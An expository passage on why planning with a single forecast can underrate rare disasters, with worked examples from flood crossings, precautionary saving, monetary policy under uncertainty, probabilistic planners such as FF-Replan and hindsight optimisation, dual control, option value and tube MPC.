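An underestimate does not by itself lead to a bad decision. In the reservoir example, a planner that used the mean inflow underestimated its nightly cost by the whole variance and still chose the best release, because the underestimate was the same for every release. What matters is how the gap differs between actions. Write it as

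$$G(u)=\mathbb{E}[C(u,W)]-C(u,\hat w)$$

where $C$ is the cost of action $u$, $W$ is the uncertain quantity and $\hat w$ is its nominal value. For the bridge the gap is 100 dollars, and for the detour it is zero. The planner believes the bridge is 30 dollars cheaper. Its choice is wrong because the difference between the gaps is larger than 30.

### When the mean is good enough

If the cost is a straight line over all possible outcomes, the gap is zero and planning on the mean is exact, however rare or extreme the outcomes are. Suppose the flood wears away the bridge gradually, doing 10,000 dollars of damage for each metre of water. A 10-metre flood still does 100,000 dollars of damage. At the mean level of one centimetre, the damage is 100 dollars, which is the true average, so the planner takes the detour.

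The table compares four ways the damage might grow. Each gives no damage at the normal level and 100,000 dollars at 10 metres, so the true average is the same for all four.

| How the damage grows with the water level | Damage at the mean level of 0.01 m (dollars) | True average damage (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the level | 100 | 100 |
| With the square of the level | 0.10 | 100 |
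| All at once, above 5 m | 0 | 100 |
| With the square root of the level | 3,162 | 100 |

If damage grows with the square of the water level, the planner underestimates average damage by a factor of a thousand, and the factor grows as the flood becomes rarer. If the 10-metre flood came once in a million days, the damage at the mean level would be a millionth of the true average.

In the last row, the planner instead overestimates the damage, because it treats a rare deep flood as a permanent puddle. The damage curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first centimetre of water does about 3 per cent of the damage of a 10-metre flood. If a 10-metre flood did only 10,000 dollars of damage along such a curve, the average damage would be 10 dollars and the truck should cross, but the planner would expect 316 dollars and take the detour.

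Planning on a mean is reckless about rare events only when the harm is concentrated at the far end of the range. A disaster with a threshold, such as a wall that overflows or a bridge that gives way, has nearly all its harm there.

### A deliberately bad forecast

The planner could instead use a pessimistic nominal value. If it assumes a 10-metre flood, it calculates that crossing would cost 100,010 dollars and correctly goes around. But it would also go around if floods came once in a million days, when a crossing costs 10.10 dollars on average. Over 1,000 trips, the detours would cost 40,000 dollars, while crossing would cost about 10,100.

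Powell and Ghadimi suggest using a percentile for roads with long delays. For this river, a percentile is hardly a compromise between the mean and the worst case. The 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the water level are all 0 metres, and every higher percentile is 10 metres, so the planner either ignores the flood or treats it as certain.

A planner that uses the 99.97th percentile makes the right choice here, because it takes the detour whenever the chance of a flood exceeds the break-even point of 3 in 10,000. But that percentile depends on the costs, because it is 1 minus 30/100,000. If a collapse cost 20,000 dollars, the right percentile would be the 99.85th, and a farmer deciding whether to move sheep off the meadow would need a different one. Whoever prepares the forecast then has to know what each user stands to lose, so prediction and planning can no longer be conveniently separated.

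### Saving for a bad year

The truck has only two roads to choose from, but some actions can vary by degrees, such as a release of water or an amount of money. The planner then adjusts the action until a little more would cost as much as it saves. Uncertainty changes the best action only if it shifts this balance by changing the average *marginal* cost. When the cost is quadratic, the marginal cost is a straight line, so uncertainty doesn't change its average. This is another way to see why Simon and Theil's theorem holds.

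Economists have worked this out most fully for household saving. In *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, Kimball (1989) distinguishes risk aversion, which is how much a person dislikes uncertainty, from *prudence*, which is how much the person changes a decision because of it. If $v(c)$ is the utility of consuming $c$, with derivatives $v'$, $v''$ and $v'''$, the usual measure of risk aversion is $-v''/v'$, and Kimball's measure of prudence is $-v'''/v''$. Leland and Sandmo had already shown that uncertain income leads people to save more when marginal utility $v'$ is convex, and Kimball's measure gives the strength of that motive.

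Someone with quadratic utility is risk averse but has no prudence. They would pay to avoid a risk, but if they can't avoid it, they save exactly as much as they would without it. A certainty-equivalent saver does the same, whatever its utility function.

Take a person who earns 100 this year. Next year's income is 100 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01. There is no interest, the two years count equally, and utility is the logarithm of consumption, so marginal utility is $1/c$. The best amount of saving $s$ makes marginal utility this year equal to average marginal utility next year:

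$$\frac{1}{100-s}=\frac{0.99}{100+s}+\frac{0.01}{10+s}$$

The right amount to save is about 3.3. The certainty-equivalent saver replaces next year's income with its mean, 99.1, and splits the total evenly between the two years. This means saving 0.45, about a seventh of the right amount.

The reason can be seen in their incentives before either of them has saved anything. Marginal utility is 0.0100 this year and averages 0.0109 next year. The bad year contributes 0.0010 of that average despite having only a 1% chance of occurring. The certainty-equivalent saver instead uses marginal utility at the mean income, which is 0.01009. The true incentive to move money into next year is therefore 0.0009, about ten times the 0.00009 that this saver calculates.

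By the saver's own utility function, the mistake is only about as bad as losing 0.1 from this year's income of 100. Saving is a poor defence against this disaster, since money put aside is usually spent in an ordinary year, and even the best saver has only 13.3 to live on in the bad one. If income in the bad year falls to 1 instead of 10, the best saving rises to 6.3 and the mistake costs about 1.1. The certainty-equivalent saver barely reacts, because its forecast falls only from 99.10 to 99.01, and it puts aside 0.495.

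### A correction that is too small

An obvious repair is to keep the single forecast and add a correction for its spread. Kimball gives one. For a small risk with variance $\sigma^2$, the saver should behave as if next year's income were certain but lower than its mean by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\times\left(-\frac{v'''}{v''}\right)$$

He calls this amount the precautionary premium. With log utility, prudence is $2/c$, so the premium is approximately $\sigma^2/c$. The variance of next year's income is about 80 and consumption is about 100, so the approximation gives a premium of 0.8, while the exact premium is about 5.7.

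The approximation is meant for small risks, and a 90 per cent fall in income is a large one. The approximation uses only the variance, and a variance of 80 could equally come from an income that is either 91 or 109 with even chances. The correction would be very nearly right for a saver with that income. The rare collapse has the same variance but needs a correction about seven times as large, because marginal utility rises so steeply as consumption approaches zero. A planner that uses both the mean and the variance has more information than one that uses only the mean, but it may still badly underrate a disaster.

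### However rare the disaster

In *On Climate Tail Risks*, Garcia Sanchez (2022) argues that some precaution is optimal no matter how low the probability of catastrophe. In his first model, a society lives off a stock of natural capital that regenerates at a steady rate. The society may at some unknown time cross a tipping point, after which regeneration stops for good. A smaller stock makes crossing more likely.

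Without the risk of a tipping point that stops the stock from regenerating, the best plan is to consume at a constant rate. A certainty-equivalent planner whose forecast is "no tipping point" would follow this plan. With the risk, the best plan starts with lower consumption and raises it over time, because a larger stock reduces the harm if regeneration stops and also makes that less likely. In a second model, shocks hit the stock itself and the planner can't influence how often they come. The only reason to keep a larger stock is then to reduce the harm from a shock, but this is still enough to lower consumption.

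This is consistent with the bridge example, where a planner that minimises average cost should cross when the chance of a flood is one in a million. The truck's planner can only spend 30 dollars extra or nothing, whereas Garcia Sanchez's planner can cut consumption by any amount, so a tiny risk can justify a tiny cut. His result gives the direction of the change but little information about its size. He says he has no empirical basis for choosing values for the parameters that govern how likely the tipping point is and how much the planner values the stock left at the end, so he tries several.

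Suppose income in the bad year of the saving problem is zero. If that happens once in a hundred times, the best saving is about 6.8, but the certainty-equivalent saver puts aside 0.5. If it happens once in a million times, the figures are about 0.07 and 0.00005. The best precaution shrinks roughly with the square root of the probability, while the certainty-equivalent one shrinks in proportion to the probability itself. The planner's relative error therefore grows as the disaster gets rarer, from about 14-fold to 1,400-fold, even as the amount at stake becomes trivial. Whether the neglect matters depends on how bad the outcome is and how easily the planner could have prevented it.

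Prudence doesn't always lead to extra saving either. Suppose the saver has no income next year and lives entirely on savings, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash that destroys 90 per cent of them. With log utility, the best choice is to save half of this year's income, whatever the chance of a crash. In a crash, each unit saved yields less, but what remains is more valuable to the saver, and the two effects cancel exactly. The certainty-equivalent saver also saves half, so relying on a single forecast does no harm here. Janiak and Rojas King (2024), in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, reach a similar conclusion about uncertain prices. A consumer with log utility is prudent by Kimball's measure but spends a constant fraction of wealth, so prudence alone doesn't guarantee extra saving against inflation.

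### When the action itself is uncertain

In the saving problem the danger comes from outside, but a central bank that sets interest rates also doesn't know how strongly the economy will respond. Policy models long left this out, according to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000). They usually allowed only for additive shocks that average zero, which don't change the best policy when the economy is linear and costs are quadratic. Brainard (1967) had already shown in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* that uncertainty about the response to policy significantly changes the best policy.

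Suppose a policymaker wants to raise output by 10 units. Each unit of action raises it by an uncertain amount $b$, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the cost is the squared distance from the target. For an action $a$, the average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[(10-ba)^2]=(10-a)^2+0.25a^2$$

The certainty-equivalent choice is 10, which hits the target on average and has an average cost of 25. The best choice is 8, with an average cost of 20. The unreliable valve in the reservoir example posed the same problem. A larger action brings the average closer to the target but also enlarges the error, and beyond 8 the larger error adds more to the cost than the closer average removes.

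Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, writes the rule in terms of $t$, the mean effect divided by its standard deviation. The best action is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+1/t^2}$$

With $t=2$, as in this example, the policymaker should do 80 per cent of what the forecast suggests, and with $t=1$ half. After the financial crisis, critics concluded from forecasts of low inflation and high unemployment that the Federal Reserve was doing too little. Williams replied that one can't judge a policy from point forecasts alone. In the example, 8 is the best choice even though the policymaker expects it to fall 2 units short. Williams adds that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, since the best response to the slump in his estimated model was still strong. If the bank has two instruments, it should use the more predictable one to its limit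 before using the other.

Brainard's rule restores some caution, but it doesn't distinguish ordinary variation from a rare disaster. Suppose each unit of a policy raises output by 0.98 units in 999 cases out of 1,000, and by 16.8 units in the other. The effect has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the rule again recommends 8 units of the policy. In the rare case, output then rises by 134 units when the target was 10. Using 8 units is still best if squared distance from the target measures the harm. But if any rise above 100 would be ruinous, the policymaker might need to stay below 6, and the formula wouldn't show that.

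### When uncertainty calls for more force

Many central bankers took Brainard's result as general advice to go slowly. In a 2024 speech as Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, Jefferson quotes his predecessor Alan Blinder in favour of "a little stodginess at the central bank". Later research found that the advice depends on what is uncertain. The main exception is when the bank doesn't know how long inflation will last, in which case it may do best to react more strongly. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to a 1979 paper by Roger Craine. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, confirmed it in a dynamic model of the economy and found that uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the best response.

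A small calculation shows the mechanism. Inflation is 10 units above target. The bank removes $u$ of them now, at a cost of $u^2$, and whatever it leaves behind is multiplied by an uncertain persistence $p$ before the next period, when the bank pays the square of what remains. Give $p$ the same mean and standard deviation as before, 1 and 0.5. The average cost is

$$u^2+\mathbb{E}[p^2](10-u)^2=u^2+1.25(10-u)^2$$

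If persistence were certain to be 1, the best action would be 5, but with persistence uncertain, the best action is about 5.6. In Brainard's problem, acting less reduces the spread of outcomes because the uncertain factor multiplies the action, whereas here acting more reduces the spread because the uncertain factor multiplies what the action leaves undone. For the same reason, caution at the bridge means going around, and caution at a reservoir with a town below it means releasing more water.

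In *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility*, Schnabel (2022) drew on this argument when inflation surged after the pandemic. Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, said that most of her colleagues had underestimated how persistent inflation would be, and she called for a forceful response. She also named a second exception: when interest rates are close to their lower limit and inflation is falling, a central bank should cut quickly while it still can. Jefferson makes a similar point about the autumn of 2008, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate effectively to zero. The lower limit increases the losses from a bad outcome, and a plan based on a mild forecast would not come near that limit.

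Caution can also backfire when other people react to it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, accept Brainard's principle as sound advice for most policymaking but find that it can fail for central banks. If the public expects the bank to be hesitant, inflation expectations drift away from the target. The bank may then have to take the strong action it had hoped to avoid, and still miss the target. This theoretical result concerns a bank that can't commit itself in advance, so it doesn't refute Williams, whose simple model leaves out such shifts in expectations.

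Schnabel cites the economist Carl Walsh's advice that central banks should assume inflation is persistent, because underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating it. In the terms used here, Walsh recommends a pessimistic nominal value, which can work. In the calculation above, a certainty-equivalent bank would choose the best action if it assumed a persistence of 1.12 instead of 1, and a policymaker would choose the best action in Brainard's problem by assuming an effect of 1.25 per unit of action. But to find either value, the planner must know the spread of the uncertain quantity and which way it affects losses, and a single forecast doesn't include that information.

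## What replanning can and cannot repair

A poor forecast does no lasting harm if the planner learns of the mistake in time to act differently. A certainty-equivalent planner often can, because it replans after every step. The third premise of the case against it is that the planner learns of some mistakes too late to prevent a disaster.

Replanning can prevent a disaster only if the planner gets some sign of it before the harm occurs, has enough time to act on that sign, and still has at least one action available that leads to an acceptable outcome. A slowly leaking tank usually meets all three conditions. A driver at full speed who first sees a broken bridge from 20 metres away doesn't have enough time to act. A ship's crew that hears of a storm two days in advance has time, but no useful action to take if there is no harbour within reach.

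### A gauge on the river

Suppose a gauge upstream of the bridge detects a fraction $q$ of floods early enough for the truck to turn off and take the detour, and never gives a false alarm. The truck crosses unless it gets a warning. On the one day in a thousand when the river floods, it pays 40 dollars if the warning comes and 100,010 if it doesn't. The average cost is

$$0.999\times 10+0.001\times\left(40q+100{,}010(1-q)\right)\approx 110-100q$$

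The detour always costs 40 dollars, so crossing is the better choice only if $q$, the fraction of floods the gauge catches, is above about 0.7. A gauge that catches half the floods cuts the average cost of crossing from 110 dollars to 60, which is still more than the cost of the detour. A gauge that catches nine in ten cuts it to 20.

The certainty-equivalent planner crosses in both cases, because its forecast is "no flood" until a warning arrives. Whether crossing is right depends on $q$, which its plan doesn't use.

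The gauge has to catch a larger share of floods when a collapse would cost more. Crossing saves 30 dollars, but without warnings collapses would cost an average of 100 dollars per crossing, so the gauge can miss at most 30 per cent of floods. If a collapse cost a million dollars, it could miss only 3 per cent. The gauge also has to catch more floods if it gives false alarms, because each one sends the truck on a needless detour. If it gives a false alarm on a third of dry days, $q$ has to exceed about 0.8.

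The cost of turning back has little effect on the threshold. Raising that cost from 40 to 1,000 dollars would raise the threshold only to about 0.71, because the truck would seldom turn back. But if the truck can't turn back at all, the gauge is worthless, however many floods it detects.

### Winning without probabilities

The best evidence that replanning is often enough comes from the 2004 International Planning Competition, in which research groups compare automated planners. That year the competition added a track for problems where actions have uncertain effects. Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, report that ten planners from seven groups entered, and that the organisers designed some of the problems to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty and replan. FF-Replan, a planner of that kind, won the track.

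*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that first converts every uncertain action into one whose result is certain, a step called *determinisation*. The program gives the converted problem to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, and follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens. Then it plans again from the new state, using the same conversion.

The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely result of each action, so it was a certainty-equivalent planner with the most likely value as its forecast. A later version turns every possible result into a separate action. If a robot sometimes drops the block it is moving, this version can choose between an action that always moves the block and one that always drops it.

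Fourteen of the 20 problems in the 2004 results involved either stacking blocks that the robot might drop or delivering boxes with trucks that might drive to the wrong city. Neither mishap is permanent, since the robot can pick the block up and the truck can drive on. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on 12 of these problems and apparently ran out of computing time on the other two. Younes and colleagues attributed its overall victory mainly to the large share of such problems, which were ordinary planning problems with some noise added.

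The 2004 version of FF-Replan did much worse on three problems with dead ends. In one, a block may explode when the robot puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The safe method is to keep putting the block down on a spare one until it explodes, then build the tower. FF-Replan succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts, and no other entrant succeeded at all. In another, a car can take either of two routes, but only one has spare tyres along the way. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, and one competitor reached it in all 30. The third was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which moving two disks at once is quicker but riskier. FF-Replan never solved it, and the best competitor solved it 17 times.

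FF-Replan did not enter the next competition, in 2006, for which Bonet and Givan (2006) list four teams. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on that competition's nine sets of problems. It had a higher success rate than the official winner on eight sets and the highest rate of any planner on five. Three of those five contained dead ends, so dead ends alone don't make a replanner fail. On one set, where a driver could die at a red light or on a long road, it succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the best entrant. Yoon and colleagues think it did well mainly because it was fast. Planners that reasoned about the probabilities were more careful in principle but often couldn't handle large problems.

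The most-likely-outcome version, which is the true certainty-equivalent planner of the two, scored zero on three of the nine sets. Yoon and colleagues explain a similar failure in a 2004 travel problem. Each leg ended with an action that rarely succeeded, and the traveller had to repeat it until it did. The most likely result of any one try was that nothing happened. The converted problem kept only that result, so it left out the rare success, just as it would leave out a rare disaster, and the traveller could never arrive.

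Yoon and colleagues call FF-Replan a "strawman" and attribute its victories to problems that did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The 2006 exploding-blocks problems were easier than the 2004 ones. FF-Replan also seems to have been lucky in the tyre problems where the choice of route mattered.

Thirty attempts are also too few to reveal a rare disaster, and the competition scored a fatal accident as one failed attempt, no worse than running out of time. The results are good evidence that replanning copes with frequent small mishaps, but almost no evidence about how it handles a one-in-a-thousand loss large enough to outweigh all the successes.

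### The climber on the roof

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) asked which problems a planner handles worse if it discards probabilities. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the planner's choice of action must affect which route it takes. The problem must also have a dead end that is more likely after one action than after another, with the goal still reachable after either. This excludes dead ends that no planner can avoid, and those that any sensible planner avoids because the goal is unreachable after the action that leads to them.

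Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but may end in a fatal fall. In Thiébaux and Little's version for the 2008 competition, the chance of a fall is 50 per cent in the story but 40 per cent in the code. The difference matters because at 50 per cent neither outcome would be the most likely one.

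Two plans can reach the ground. Climbing down alone takes one action and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions and always succeeds. The blog post describes what happens under three ways of removing the probabilities.

If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, it assumes that climbing down alone will work. That plan is one action shorter, so the climber takes it and dies in 40 per cent of cases. A forecast of this kind leaves out any disaster that is less likely than another outcome, even if the disaster is common.

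If the planner turns every outcome into a separate action, its list includes both "climb down and land safely" and "climb down and fall". It chooses the safe landing, as if it could choose the outcome, and again the climber goes down alone. This planner can take even greater risks than one that uses a single forecast. If the chance of a fall were 90 per cent, a planner that assumed the most likely outcome would expect the fall and call for help, while the all-outcomes planner would still count on landing safely. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, warn that it can choose actions with a high probability of catastrophe. It guarantees only that every action it takes begins some plan with a nonzero chance of success.

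The third method also makes every outcome a separate action, but gives each one a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Landing safely without the ladder has a penalty of $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51. Calling for help and using the ladder are both certain, so their total penalty is zero, and the climber calls for help.

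Only this third method gets the climber problem right, but it ignores every drawback of a plan except improbability. At the bridge it would choose the detour even if the river flooded only once in a billion days, because crossing would carry a tiny penalty and the detour would carry none.

Penalizing each outcome by the negative log of its probability also does not account for the chance to try again. Suppose a climber can jump, which is safe 70 per cent of the time and otherwise fatal, or throw a rope at a hook, which works half the time and does no harm when it fails. The penalty is 0.36 for a safe jump and 0.69 for a successful throw, so the planner chooses the jump, even though the climber could keep throwing the rope until it caught.

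Replanning cannot help the climber who goes down alone, because the fall follows directly from the first action without any warning, and the climber does not survive to replan.

### Assuming the worst at every step

A carefully chosen forecast can still solve some problems of this kind. In the triangle tireworld, another problem from Little and Thiébaux, a car crosses a triangular network of roads and may get a flat tyre after any move. If it does, it can go on only if there is a spare where it stopped, and only one path to the goal has spares at every stop. A planner that assumes the tyres will hold has no reason to prefer that path. If it assumes a flat after every move, only that path reaches the goal, so the planner takes it. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, point out that this assumption gives the optimal policy for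 networks of every size.

This nominal value is pessimistic, but it happens to work well here because the only route that stays open under permanent bad luck is also the best one. The same pessimism would leave the traveller in the 2004 competition with no plan, since the action that ended each leg would always fail.

Somebody therefore has to work out which forecast suits the problem. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) learn a good way to convert small versions of a problem into deterministic ones, then use it on larger versions. They judge a conversion by how well the resulting plans perform in the original problem, with its probabilities. So the probabilities that the planner ignores still affect the choice of forecast, but a disaster that can happen only in the large version would not.

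Their 2019 paper also describes a compromise between one forecast and the full model. The planner treats some outcomes of each action as normal and the rest as exceptions. It considers every outcome with its true probability until $k$ exceptions have occurred in the plan, then assumes that only normal outcomes will follow. With one normal outcome per action and $k=0$, this is the FF-Replan of 2004.

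Allowing one exception would be enough at the bridge, because the calculation would then include the collapse and put the average cost of crossing at 110 dollars. A disaster that takes two unlikely events in a row, such as a flood after the gauge has broken, would require two exceptions. Each extra exception adds more of these combinations to the plan, but also more states for the planner to search.

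RFF, the planner that won the 2008 competition, kept adding partial plans, each computed with FF on a deterministic version of the problem, until the probability of reaching a situation it had no plan for fell below a set threshold. This protects well against common surprises, but the threshold limits only the probability of a surprise, not the damage it does. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a one-in-a-thousand collapse could stay outside the plan. Later planners have not removed the problem. Schmalz writes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that state-of-the-art replanners still can't guarantee that they will find an optimal solution or reach the goal.

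### Planning with hindsight

Another repair is to plan for many possible futures instead of one. *Hindsight optimisation* fixes in advance, at random, what every action would lead to at every later step. This gives one future with no uncertainty, which a fast planner can solve. The method draws many such futures, averages the result of each available first action over them, and takes the action with the best average. Likely outcomes appear in more of the futures, so this method, unlike FF-Replan, takes the probabilities into account. FF-Hindsight, a planner built this way, solved problems that researchers had designed to defeat planners like FF-Replan.

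But it still gives the planner too much knowledge. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, show this by comparing two formulas. Let $C(s,F,\pi)$ be the cost of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in future $F$. The true lowest average cost, and the estimate from hindsight optimisation, are

$$V^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_F\left[C(s,F,\pi)\right]$$

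$$V^{\text{hind}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_F\left[\min_{\pi}\ C(s,F,\pi)\right]$$

The first line uses one policy for every future. The second uses the best policy for each future, as if the planner knew which future it was in. The best policy for a given future costs no more in that future than the shared policy does, so the second value can never be higher than the first. The second value is the average performance of the prescient planner, which Boyd used as an unreachable ideal.

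This can lead to disaster. Suppose a one-way road leads to a fork with two bridges. One of them will collapse under the truck, and nobody can tell which. The trip costs 10 dollars over the sound bridge, and the detour still costs 40. Each sampled future specifies which bridge is sound, so the planner always picks that bridge and estimates the cost of the one-way road at 10 dollars. The actual driver has to guess, and the average cost is 50,010 dollars.

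Sampling more futures doesn't help, because the planner solves each one as if it knew in advance what would happen. Replanning reveals the danger when the truck reaches the fork and the planner has to compare the two bridges, each with an average cost of 50,010, but by then the truck can't turn around. On a two-way road it could go back, and the mistake would waste only some fuel.

How the planner combines sampled futures matters too. Yoon and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler method that finds a plan for each sampled future and takes the most common first action. On the roof, climbing down alone is the shortest plan in 60 per cent of futures, so this method would choose it. Averaging the costs across futures avoids this mistake, as long as a fatal fall is given a large enough cost.

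A shortcut in the 2010 paper reintroduces a similar risk. To save time, the improved planner evaluates only first actions that begin the best plan in at least one sampled future. In an example from Yoon, Ruml and colleagues, one safe action always leads to the goal but takes an extra step, while each of many risky actions reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. In almost every future, at least one risky action works, so the best plan for that future begins with a risky action. With ten risky actions, the safe one is best in only 1 future in 1,024, so a planner that samples 30 futures has about a 97 per cent chance of never considering it.

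Rare disasters also tend to be missing from the samples. The same paper calls sampling "notoriously weak when unlikely outcomes contribute disproportionately to an action's value". Its remedy is to add one future in which the planner can choose every outcome. This works well for the traveller who needs a rare success, because the planner will find the lucky outcome and use it, but it doesn't help reveal a flood, because the planner will choose better weather.

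A better remedy for disasters is importance sampling, which draws outcomes in proportion to their probability times the loss they cause. But according to the paper, the right distribution is seldom easy to work out from a problem's description.

### Learning only by accident

The warnings so far have been free, but a planner may have to pay for them. A gauge that catches nine floods in ten lowers the best average cost from 40 dollars a trip to 20, so it is worth up to 20 dollars a trip to a planner that weighs all the outcomes. A certainty-equivalent planner would pay nothing for the gauge, just as it would not pay to have the cracked bridge inspected, even though the gauge would save it about 90 dollars a trip.

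Control engineers have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term *dual control*. An action changes the state of a system and may also change what the controller can learn about the system. In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain that ordinary adaptive control learns only from past observations, while a dual controller also considers how future observations will improve its later decisions. A certainty-equivalent controller learns only from whatever it happens to observe.

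Klenske and Hennig illustrate this with a system that has a single state $x$ and a target of zero. A simplified version is

$$x_{\text{next}}=x+bu+\text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is the action and $b$ is its unknown effect. Suppose $x=1$, the noise has variance 1, and the controller's estimate of $b$ has mean 1 and variance 9, so even the direction of the action's effect is uncertain. If there is no penalty on the action itself, the certainty-equivalent controller treats $b$ as exactly 1 and chooses $u=-1$. A *cautious* controller, which minimises the average cost of the next step, chooses $u=-0.1$.

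| Controller | Action | Average squared distance from the target, without the noise | Variance of the estimate of $b$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Cautious | −0.1 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The certainty-equivalent controller does nine times as badly at the next step as one that does nothing. It also learns a great deal about $b$, but only as a by-product of acting forcefully. The cautious controller avoids the damage but learns almost nothing, so it faces nearly the same uncertainty next time. If the uncertainty is large enough, its actions shrink almost to zero and it never learns at all, however far the system is from its target. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Caution about the next step, as in Brainard's rule for central banks, doesn't by itself make a planner look for information.

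A controller has to look at least two steps ahead for learning to help. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, average loss is lowest when the first action is slightly above or below zero, because the controller learns from the result and does better on the second step.

But even for this tiny system, the average cost has no exact formula, and Klenske and Hennig describe optimal dual control as practically unsolvable in most cases. In the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse developed an approximation that starts from the certainty-equivalent plan. It estimates how later observations would change the cost if the system strayed from that plan, adds the cost of the remaining uncertainty, and chooses the current action that minimizes the total. A single forecast can therefore be a useful starting point if another part of the calculation accounts for uncertainty.

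Experimenting can also be dangerous, as when someone tests how much weight a bridge can take by driving heavier and heavier trucks over it. Klenske and Hennig note that a controller in a single, continuing trial can't count on returning to a state it knows, so it has to explore carefully to avoid disaster.

### Keeping a choice open

Sometimes the planner will get the information without seeking it, and only has to avoid doing anything irreversible before then. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*, an idea discussed by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry.

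Suppose a company can fell a hillside forest now for a profit of $100,000, or next year for $95,000. There is a 1 per cent chance that the trees are holding up the slope above a village, in which case felling them would cause a landslide costing $5 million. A survey already under way will settle the question before next year.

A planner that forecasts "no landslide" fells the trees now. So does a planner that forecasts the average loss, although that forecast gave the right answer at the bridge. It subtracts 50,000 dollars for the average landslide loss and compares a gain of 50,000 from felling now with 45,000 from felling next year and nothing from never felling.

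The better policy is to wait for the survey and fell the trees only if the slope is safe. That gives a profit of 95,000 dollars in 99 cases out of 100 and nothing in the other, or 94,050 on average, which is 44,050 dollars more than felling now. The planner that used the average loss did account for the landslide, but it missed that next year's decision could depend on the survey, because it treated the average loss as certain.

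Replanning comes too late here as well. Next year the company will read the survey, update its forecast and solve the problem again, but the trees will be gone. If the company could restore the forest at little cost, felling now would do little harm.

If waiting a year cut the profit to less than about 50,500 dollars, felling now would again be better on average, although a company that especially wanted to avoid a landslide might still prefer to wait.

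## Safety margins, several forecasts and probability limits

The logging company could have waited for its survey, but a planner often has to act before it gets more information. Engineers can still make it more cautious while keeping most of the simplicity of a single forecast. They can leave a margin for error around the plan, give the planner several forecasts, or limit the probability of failure.

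### Planning against a stricter limit

Suppose the river always stays within 1 metre of its forecast level, and the bridge stands at any level up to 5 metres. A certainty-equivalent planner with a forecast of 4.5 metres would send the truck across and sometimes lose it. If an engineer lowers the planner's limit to 4 metres, the planner sends the truck on the detour instead, and the bridge never collapses under the truck. Control engineers call this *constraint tightening*, and it changes only one number in the problem the planner solves.

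In the original bridge example, a 1-metre margin would do nothing, because the forecast is at or near 0 metres and the flood adds 10 metres at once. To stop the truck, the margin would have to cover about the whole 5 metres, and it would then stop the truck every day.

A reserve is a margin in the form of stock or spare capacity. Powell and Ghadimi give the examples of hospitals that keep O-minus blood, which any patient can receive, and drivers who trust the estimated travel time but leave early. Grid operators require spare generating capacity in case a generator fails or the wind drops. A reserve can help even when nobody has modelled the cause of a shortage. Spare capacity of 500 megawatts covers the loss of any 500-megawatt generator, whatever the reason, though not the loss of two at once.

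### Tube MPC

Someone has to decide how large the margin should be. *Tube MPC* calculates it from a stated bound on the disturbances.

The controller plans a nominal path, which the system would follow if nothing disturbed it, and applies a fixed rule to correct any deviation. If $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ are the planned state and action, the actual action is

$$u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x)$$

where $K$ sets the strength of the correction. Given $K$ and the bound on disturbances, an engineer can work out in advance how far the real system could stray. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) describes the result as a tube around the nominal path that contains every path the system could take. The planner tightens each limit by the size of the tube. If the nominal path stays within the tightened limits, the real one stays within the true limits.

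The correction rule keeps the tube narrow. In an example from the textbook *MPC book 2nd edition 4th printing*, every step adds a disturbance between −1 and 1 to the state. If the controller fixes all its actions in advance, the state can be 20 units off course after 20 steps, and the possible error keeps growing. If the controller instead removes half of the current deviation at each step, the error never exceeds 2. According to the textbook, engineers want a shortcut like the tube because checking the limits separately for every sequence of disturbances can require more than a million constraints in process control.

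*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) reports that planning with a tube takes little more computation than ordinary MPC. The guarantee covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, even the worst.

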